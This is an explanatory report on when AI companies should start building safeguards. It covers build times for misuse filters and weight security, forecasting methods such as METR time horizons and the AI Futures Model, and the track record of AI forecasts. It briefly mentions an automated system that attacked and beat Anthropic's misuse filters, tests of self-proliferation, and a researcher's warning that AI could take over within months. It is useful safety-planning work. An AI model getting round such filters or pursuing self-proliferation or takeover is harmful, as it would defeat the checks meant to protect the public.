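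Managers can lose more time after the results come in. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* warns that people under deadline pressure may dismiss early signs of danger as false alarms and then spend their effort justifying the dismissal. Infrequent reviews also cause delay, since a company that checks the forecast every six months may take almost that long to notice that the trigger condition has been met. Sarma and colleagues think even annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s.

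The building time is also uncertain, and the margin is a rough way to allow for that. In the worked example, suppose the safeguard has a one-in-five chance of taking 24 months instead of 12, regardless of how fast AI progresses. The chance of being late then rises from about 18 percent to about 24 percent. Adding the three-month margin gives almost the same figure, because the chance of arrival within 15 months is 25 percent.

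### How long do real safeguards take?

Filters against misuse can be deployed quickly if the research already exists. The protections for Claude Opus 4 included AI models that monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons, along with more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic decided to introduce them after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and they were active by May, about three months later. But Anthropic had already developed the filtering method. The first version of the policy behind the protections dates from September 2023, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), twenty months before the protections became active. A company starting from nothing should expect to need closer to twenty months than three.

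Later repairs are faster. When someone finds a way past the filters, Anthropic aims to strengthen them within days to weeks. AI can also speed up the search for weaknesses. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on an automated system that attacked three generations of its filters with eight questions, and matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations. This took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the human competitions. A company should update its estimate of its response time as well as its forecast, because advances in AI can shorten both.

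Protecting a model's weights takes longer, and the time needed depends on who might try to steal them. RAND (2024) defined five security levels. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, while Level 5 should stop most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND considered Level 5 impossible at the time and warned that parts of the work might take years. It advised organisations that need to move up several levels quickly to start the slowest measures early, alongside the easier ones.

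Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed schedule for Level 5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their task force, founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The standard's first draft concentrates on things nobody can add at short notice, such as secure buildings and chips with built-in protections, which companies must discuss with chipmakers while the chips are still being designed. Once these are in place, a company should be able to activate the full protections within six months of deciding to. Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year government programme with the same aim, including small secure facilities that could house a model if people discover only after training that it needs protection. Know-how can be as hard to guard as weights, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues,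 says that some measures to protect it from states might also need years of preparation.

Separating preparation from activation gives a company two triggers. Suppose preparation takes 36 months, activation takes 6, and the margin is 3. Preparation should start when the chosen percentile of lead time falls to 45 months, and activation when it falls to 9. The two triggers can use different percentiles. Preparation mainly costs money, so a low percentile makes sense. Activation slows research because it means working on isolated networks under strict controls, so a company might require a greater chance of arrival first. With the forecast in the worked example, a company using the 25th percentile would already be 30 months late in starting to prepare.

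Anthropic's plans show how close response time and lead time can be. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon. It aims to complete most of a broad set of security improvements by July 2027, but thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. A company with that target that planned around the earliest date would be late unless it finished ahead of schedule, as Anthropic hopes to do. Work can also be delayed. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of its isolated-network project from 15 May to 30 September because it needed the staff for other security work. That delay is longer than the three-month margin in the worked example.

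The response time for a safeguard that depends on unfinished research is little more than a guess. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives an imaginary case in which a company's safety research must make the most advanced AI about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger nearly six times. If the company devotes all its computing power to the work, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is at least 17.2 months. If the research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months and miss the example's 30-month deadline. According to the paper, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

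Laws can take even longer. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 40 months after the European Commission proposed it, and most of its duties were due to apply later. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper on AI-controlled robots, separates delays in seeing what companies have deployed from delays in how institutions respond, and recommends measuring each. It also proposes rules that adjust when a set trigger is met. A legislature could use this approach to pass emergency powers in advance, and a shrinking lead time would then activate them without a new law.

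## How is the time until a dangerous capability estimated?

To use a lead-time rule, a company needs a forecast that gives percentiles. Forecasters can extend a trend in test results, build a model of AI research, or ask experts for their judgement. Published forecasts usually combine these methods. A company can also watch for lesser abilities that tend to appear before the dangerous one.

### Extending a trend

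Many forecasts start from METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that an AI model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the AI works on it. A model usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

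*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes a person three seconds. Another, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks and earned bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, the researchers estimated the length.

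Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half for any β. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the study, had a horizon of 59 minutes and a β of about 1, so its predicted chance of success is 33 percent on a task of about two hours and 80 percent on one of about 15 minutes.

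Finally, the researchers plotted the models' horizons against their release dates. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 171 to 249). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. By then, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

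Suppose a company wants to know when the horizon will reach a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. To grow from 27 hours to 167, the horizon has to double about 2.6 times (log₂ 6.2 ≈ 2.6). The table also includes a doubling time from January 2026, when METR (2026) revised its tasks and measured the trend among models released since 2023.

| Doubling time | Trend it describes | Time from 27 to 167 hours |
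|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models released from 2019 to early 2025 | 18 months |
| 4.3 months | Models since 2023, as measured in January 2026 | 11 months |
| 3.6 months | The pace reported in November 2026 | 9.5 months |

A company that must start work when the lead time reaches 15 months would wait if it used the seven-month figure and start at once if it used either of the others. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which years are fitted. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about three months when they looked only at models from 2024, but they thought an extrapolation from so few models would not be robust. METR reported a similar pace in November 2026.

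Errors in the horizon itself matter less, though they can still use up a safety margin. METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. A factor of two is one doubling, or 3.6 months at the latest pace, which is more than the three-month margin in the earlier worked example. The curve fitting can also lower the estimated horizon when a model's record improves. When METR's analyst changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The change made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

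The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, which would shift the 9.5-month estimate by about a month. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the estimate by more than four months.

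However, multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks become only slightly harder for AI as they lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models such as GPT-4 progressed through this easier range, which may account for some of the doublings in a trend that includes them.

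### Which horizon is dangerous?

A working month is a convenient length, but nobody has shown that a one-month horizon corresponds to a particular danger. Researchers have not agreed on the horizon at which a model could guide a novice through building a biological weapon, and METR's tasks mostly involve computing. METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Each tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, which take a year at the latest pace and nearly two years at the old one.

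Forecasters cannot agree on a horizon even for the full automation of coding, which is much closer to what METR tests. The AI Futures Project defines an *Automated Coder* as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought this required from three years to one, at 80 percent reliability, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. If the horizon doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo then assumed, that change alone makes the estimated arrival date about six months earlier. By August, the three forecasters doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

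The level of reliability to require also depends on the danger. Someone who can attack thousands of computers may need only occasional success, while someone following instructions for a dangerous experiment may need nearly every step to be right. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 percent reliability were about a fifth as long as those at 50 percent. At the most recent rate of growth, requiring 80 percent would make the estimated arrival date about eight months later.

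Real work is also messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the AI models' success rate by about eight percentage points.

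Data from inside AI companies are consistent with this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), citing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, which puts their horizon on this work at roughly a few hours. Results vary widely by task. The agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

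*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with the horizons that benchmark scores would imply for the same models. At 80 percent reliability, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the latest pace. Naam also argues that horizons on real work grow more slowly, but the OpenAI data behind this claim cover only June to October 2026. Kwa and colleagues had found similar rates of improvement on their more and less messy tasks, though even the messier tasks were tidy compared with real research.

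A company could ask experts what test score would indicate a dangerous capability. Kwa and colleagues mention a study in which cybersecurity specialists related scores on a hacking benchmark to the ability to develop malware without human help. The company would then extrapolate the trend in benchmark scores to estimate when they will reach the level the specialists chose. The forecast should also include the specialists' uncertainty about that level, which widens the range of dates.

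### Modelling AI research

A straight trend line omits the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes this feedback. Its central quantity is *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the computing power for the same result raises effective compute tenfold.

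In the model, rising effective compute lets AI automate more coding, and later more of the judgement about which experiments to run (what forecasters call *research taste*). Research then goes faster and makes the software more efficient, which raises effective compute again. Progress can keep accelerating through research taste alone if each doubling of effective compute improves taste by more than the next doubling requires. With Lifland's settings, the original version gave this a 38 percent chance.

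To estimate when a milestone will be reached, the forecasters must choose how much effective compute it requires. They then run the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and the spread of results gives the percentiles that a lead-time rule needs.

At first, they set the requirement for an Automated Coder from METR's time horizons, so the model inherited the problem of choosing a horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set it, using AI companies' revenue and the *coding speedup*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies. They prefer the speedup and explain it with a simple formula. A speedup of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate:

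months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(required speedup − 1) / (present speedup − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speedup of 2, a required speedup of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The speedup minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The exact requirement matters fairly little, which is an advantage of this method. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months to the lead time. The present speedup matters much more. An experiment by METR found a speedup between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Staff at Anthropic put their own speedup at about 4. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, a speedup of 1.04 gives a lead time of 44 months and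 a speedup of 4 gives 13 months.

The horizon, speedup and revenue methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. However, each method estimates only the effective compute required for an Automated Coder. All three rely on the same simulation of how quickly effective compute will grow, so their agreement is not evidence that the simulation is right.

Each forecaster weighted the methods and added personal judgement. These were their forecasts for the Automated Coder in August 2026:

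| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts' early dates are within five months of each other, while their late dates are forty years apart. In August 2026, all three forecasts would have met a 15-month trigger at the 10th percentile, but only Kokotajlo's would have met it at the median. A company that plans for early arrival can therefore sometimes act without settling its forecasters' largest disagreements.

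The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This suits a lead-time trigger because forecasters then cannot give a later date on the grounds that the trigger itself will slow development.

The AI Futures Model's complexity is a weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it and offers an alternative with eight. Its author accepts that detail can make a model more accurate, but warns that a detailed model can also fit past data too closely and depend heavily on its assumptions. The author particularly objects to how much the AI Futures Model's results depended on time horizons.

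By November 2026, METR had estimated how much faster research was going at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, and kept only the simulations that matched this speedup. They were forecasting a later milestone, an AI that a company would value above its entire human research staff. The median date in those simulations was February 2027. A simpler extrapolation, which assumed no further acceleration, gave July or September 2027.

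Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence, but here it gave a lot of weight to unusual simulations. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 percent chance of so much acceleration by then. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later again.

### Asking experts

These models already rely partly on expert judgement. The survey of Anthropic's staff suggested that the coding speedup minus 1 was doubling every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used five months instead, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

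*Expert elicitation* means asking experts for such judgements directly. An organiser defines an event and asks each expert for several points on a curve, such as the years by which they see a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that it will have happened. The organiser then fits a smooth curve to each expert's answers and averages the curves. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed thousands of AI researchers, combines its forecasts in this way. A company could read any percentile of lead time from the averaged curve.

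Forecasters can estimate when a model will reach a particular score on a test of a dangerous capability. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), from Google DeepMind, describes tests of abilities such as persuasion, hacking and self-proliferation (copying itself and acquiring resources). The researchers also asked professional forecasters when AI would reach high scores. The median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the ability. These questions have clear answers because anyone with the tests can check whether a model has reached the score.

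A model can score high on a test without being dangerous. According to Kwa and colleagues, the DeepMind project also asked forecasters whether AI would be among the public's top concerns by 2030, assuming particular benchmark results. A company could similarly ask biologists how likely it is that a model scoring 80 percent on a certain test could guide a novice through making a weapon. The company could then combine their answer with a forecast of the score to estimate when a model will have that ability.

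Estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, some researchers named the year by which they saw a given chance of machines outperforming humans at every task, while others gave the chance that this would happen by a given year. The first group's median answer for a 50 percent chance was 40 years away, but the second group's median estimate of the chance within 40 years was only 30 percent. Later AI Impacts surveys also found that people tended to give earlier forecasts when naming a year.

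This *framing effect* is awkward for a lead-time trigger because both questions should lead to the same decision. With the 2016 answers, a company that acts once the median lead time falls to 40 years would act if it had asked experts for a year, but wait if it had asked them for a probability. If it switched from the probability question to the year question between two reviews, lead time would drop, and a shortening-rate trigger might fire even though no expert had changed their mind.

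The company could put each question to half of its experts at every review. The difference between the halves' answers would show the size of the effect, and the company could start work when either half's answers met the trigger condition. The survey was about an event decades away, so the effect may be smaller for an ability that experts expect within a year or two. The company would have to measure the effect on its own questions.

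### Early signs in the models themselves

A company could also watch for a *precursor*, a lesser ability it expects to appear before the dangerous one. For example, a model might learn to exploit known software flaws before it can find new ones. If tests detect the precursor early enough, the company can start work on the safeguard without a precise estimate of when the dangerous ability will arrive.

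In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that companies cannot count on a precursor ability to warn them of a dangerous one. The precursor has to exist, be measurable by tests, and appear long enough before the dangerous ability for someone to respond. If the gap between the two abilities is shorter than the time between tests, the dangerous one may arrive before the next test. If a single improvement produces both at once, even frequent testing gives no warning.

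For the safeguard that takes twelve months to build, a precursor would have to appear about 18 months before the dangerous capability to guarantee enough time if the company tests every six months, because it may go unnoticed for almost six months. It would have to appear even earlier if the tests take long to run or analyse. As with a buffer measured in capability, the company still needs a forecast to estimate how many months separate the precursor from the dangerous capability.

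Tests may also miss the precursor because the testers have not found the best way to use the model. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of software flaws known as buffer overflows. With better supporting software, and without any new training, the same model exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A company that relied on the original result would have thought the ability was much further away than it was.

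There is some evidence that precursors can give precise warning when researchers understand how an ability forms. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They differed only in their random starting points. Howe wanted to predict when each would learn *induction*, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "A B" has appeared before, a model with this ability predicts B after the next A.

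Before a transformer learns induction, part of it typically begins to track the previous word. Howe measured this change and used it to forecast when induction would follow. The warning came a median of 975 training steps ahead, about 15 percent of the training needed. When Howe calibrated the forecast on half of the models, its 300-step range contained the actual step for all 15 of the others. The model's overall prediction error ranked the models just as well, but only about 50 steps ahead.

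Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new models. The predicted range was right for all ten models with a different network size and less repetitive text, and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. The rule failed when Howe changed the pace of learning, because the gap between precursor and ability could more than double. But the precursor consistently appeared after about 84 percent of the training that induction required, and a rule based on this fraction was right for all five further models.

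Howe also tested for false alarms by training models without repeated text, so that they could not learn induction. None of the ten models trained on the simpler language set off the alarm, but all ten trained on a language where tracking the previous word was useful for another reason did. Requiring an early trace of the copying behaviour as well as the internal change removed these false alarms.

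This answers part of Barnett and Thiergart's objection by showing that at least one ability follows a precursor by a predictable gap. Howe found the same order of events in published models from three other families. But induction is a simple ability whose mechanism researchers already understood, and most dangerous abilities have no known precursor of this kind. AI companies also cannot calibrate a forecast on dozens of copies of their largest models, as Howe did with small ones.

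The short notice would be a problem even if the method worked on the largest models. If an ability emerged six months into training and its precursor appeared 84 percent of the way to that point, the company would have about one month's warning. That is enough time to pause training, but not to build a safeguard that takes a year.

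## How accurate have these estimates been?

In recent years, AI has done well on difficult tests earlier than most forecasters expected, often by several years. A company that relied on their forecasts would have started its safeguards late or not at all. Forecasters have also overestimated AI, notably how much it would help beginners in a laboratory, and several famous predictions about AI did not come true by their deadlines.

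### A trigger that would not have fired

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) examined when large language models might gain abilities useful for making biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters took part. One of the abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work and was developed with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

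Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Its score of 43.8 percent beat 94 percent of expert virologists, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the top team.

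Suppose a company had used these forecasts in early 2025 and planned to start building a safeguard once the median lead time fell to 15 months. The median was more than five years, so the company would have waited until the April test results showed that AI had already crossed the threshold. A safeguard that takes a year to build would then have been ready in spring 2026, a year late. Anthropic, which was acting on tests of its own models, had its protections against this kind of misuse working by May 2025.

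A model that does well on a virology test may still not enable a beginner to make a virus, and forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners do this. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks trying to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had the AI models of mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The table gives the share of novices who completed all three tasks.

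| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit from AI. But the median forecast implied about twenty successes in the AI group, which was clearly wrong. After seeing the results, forecasters expected only 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

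Forecasters can therefore be too slow or too fast depending on how a company defines its threshold. A trigger based on a test score would have fired too late. If the threshold had been beginners succeeding in the laboratory, which is closer to the actual danger, forecasts like these could have set off the trigger too early. However, there has been only one such trial, and it used models that are now more than a year old.

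### How recent forecasts scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and someone who assumed that what they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

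Todd forecast faster progress than most people did. Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
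| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, four to five years away. AI reached 94 percent in 13 months, so the estimated lead time was roughly four times too long.

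Todd identifies two mistakes in the forecasts. Progress had recently sped up, and Todd did not know whether this would last, so the forecasts often assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new. The faster pace continued, so these forecasts were too slow. Todd had also misjudged how test scores rise. If one improvement raises a score from 2 to 4 percent, a later improvement of the same size may raise it from 10 to 20 percent, not from 10 to 12. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

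A single bad assumption can cause an even larger error. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on an older forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra predicted spending on AI and the price of computing power quite well, but assumed that algorithms improve by 30 percent a year when the true figure was 200 percent. A tenfold improvement takes almost nine years at 30 percent and about two at 200 percent. Cotra's 30 percent figure came mainly from one paper about progress on one task.

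AI progress in mathematics came sooner than almost everyone expected. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had estimated a 7 percent chance of this happening by December 2027. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) estimated a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040.

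The panel made a similar mistake in 2026, when the faster trend was already well known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. When it began, the longest time horizon at 80 percent reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. That was METR's figure for 2019 to early 2025, but in January 2026 METR had already reported 4.3 months for recent models. On 8 May, less than three weeks into the survey, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, so nearly all the growth that the median expert expected by the end of the year had already happened.

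Slow testing probably explains part of this. Todd dates the three-hour horizon to April, so the experts may have started from a measurement that was already out of date. The experts gave a 50 percent chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, whereas the superforecasters' median was 2028. At the pace METR measured in January, getting from Mythos's level to an eight-hour horizon would take about six months.

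Relying on the forecasters who expected the fastest progress would have made the estimates somewhat more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60 percent on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. Their forecast was much closer than the median, but still several years too slow if progress continues.

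The institute's 2022 tournament showed the same tendency over a longer period. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Yet both groups were far too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Because the forecasters erred in both directions, a company cannot assume that they will always underestimate the pace of progress.

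The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the tournament's forecasts with a formula that extended current trends. Neither individual forecasters nor the median of all their forecasts beat the formula. Some questions were about things that change slowly, which helped the formula somewhat. Even so, if a company's experts give a much later date than a trend line does, the company should ask them why.

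### Predictions that came due too soon

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent public predictions. By September 2026, it had graded five, and only the one about a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal had come true. AI did not make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and in 2025 it did not write 90 percent of code, become smarter than any human or join the workforce as agents in the way company leaders had predicted.

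These predictions are not a fair sample, because the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing ones. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, though for a lead-time rule an error of a few months is very different from an error of ten years.

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, allows a more exact comparison because it contains many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to 75 percent, and by August 2026 to between 70 and 90 percent. At 75 percent, a development predicted to take 12 months takes 16. This error is in the safer direction and much smaller than the fourfold error on FrontierMath.

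The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent figure relied mostly on measures such as test scores and the construction of data centres. The speedup that AI gave to software research had reached only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Todd's figures support this. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The criticism about research speed still stood in August, although Lifland and colleagues said part of the shortfall arose because they had overestimated how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

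### How the dates have moved

For abilities that AI does not yet have, we can only check whether forecasters keep changing their minds. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that AI Impacts' median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date for the full automation of jobs moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The two dates for the first milestone are 13 years apart, so whenever machines reach it, at least one date will be wrong by six and a half years or more.

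Part of the change may have come from a different mix of respondents, since AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two. Estimates have also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that a group surveyed in 2016 and asked the same question again in 2019 moved its combined date for human-level AI from 2062 to 2076. A company that tied its safeguards to that group's estimates would have relaxed them just before several years of rapid progress.

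The AI Futures Project's revisions are more useful for near-term planning because the forecasters publish their reasons. The table contains two milestones, the Automated Coder and the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher. A company would choose a Superhuman AI Researcher over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| 2026 update | Milestone | Forecaster | Old median | New median | Main reasons given |
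|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons, and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April | Automated Coder | Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
| August | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | Similar dates from three methods, and progress close to *AI 2027* |
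| August | Automated Coder | Lifland | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | New methods, with extra time for model errors and shortages of data |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 | 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues also moved their dates for a third milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, about a year and a half earlier. Such an AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. That spring, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had expected AI to meet a similar but somewhat lower standard in 2050. A company's choice of forecasters could therefore change its lead time by more than twenty years.

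The November revision was larger than the table shows. In August, the forecasters wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident" because their evidence and methods had improved, and Lifland expected the Automated Coder in January 2030. By November, all the forecasters, including Lifland, thought the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, so Lifland's date for the Automated Coder must have moved at least two years earlier in under three months.

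Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both earlier and later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. That milestone differs from those in the table, so the dates do not form a single series. But a company that had postponed its safeguards after the later forecast would have had to hurry to put them in place in 2026.

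### The argument over the November revision

The November dates relied heavily on one METR study. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, reading internal data and interviewing staff. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined test score, up from about 15. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

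This range makes a large difference to lead time. A threshold that is 24 months away at the old pace is 22 months away at 1.1 times that pace, 13 months away at 1.9 times and 8 months away at 2.9 times. A company with a 15-month trigger would wait if the pace were 1.1 times the old one, but start at once if it were 1.9 or 2.9 times.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the supporting evidence.

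Forecasts differed widely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under half, and thought some people were overreacting. He also thought many should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already been describing this acceleration.

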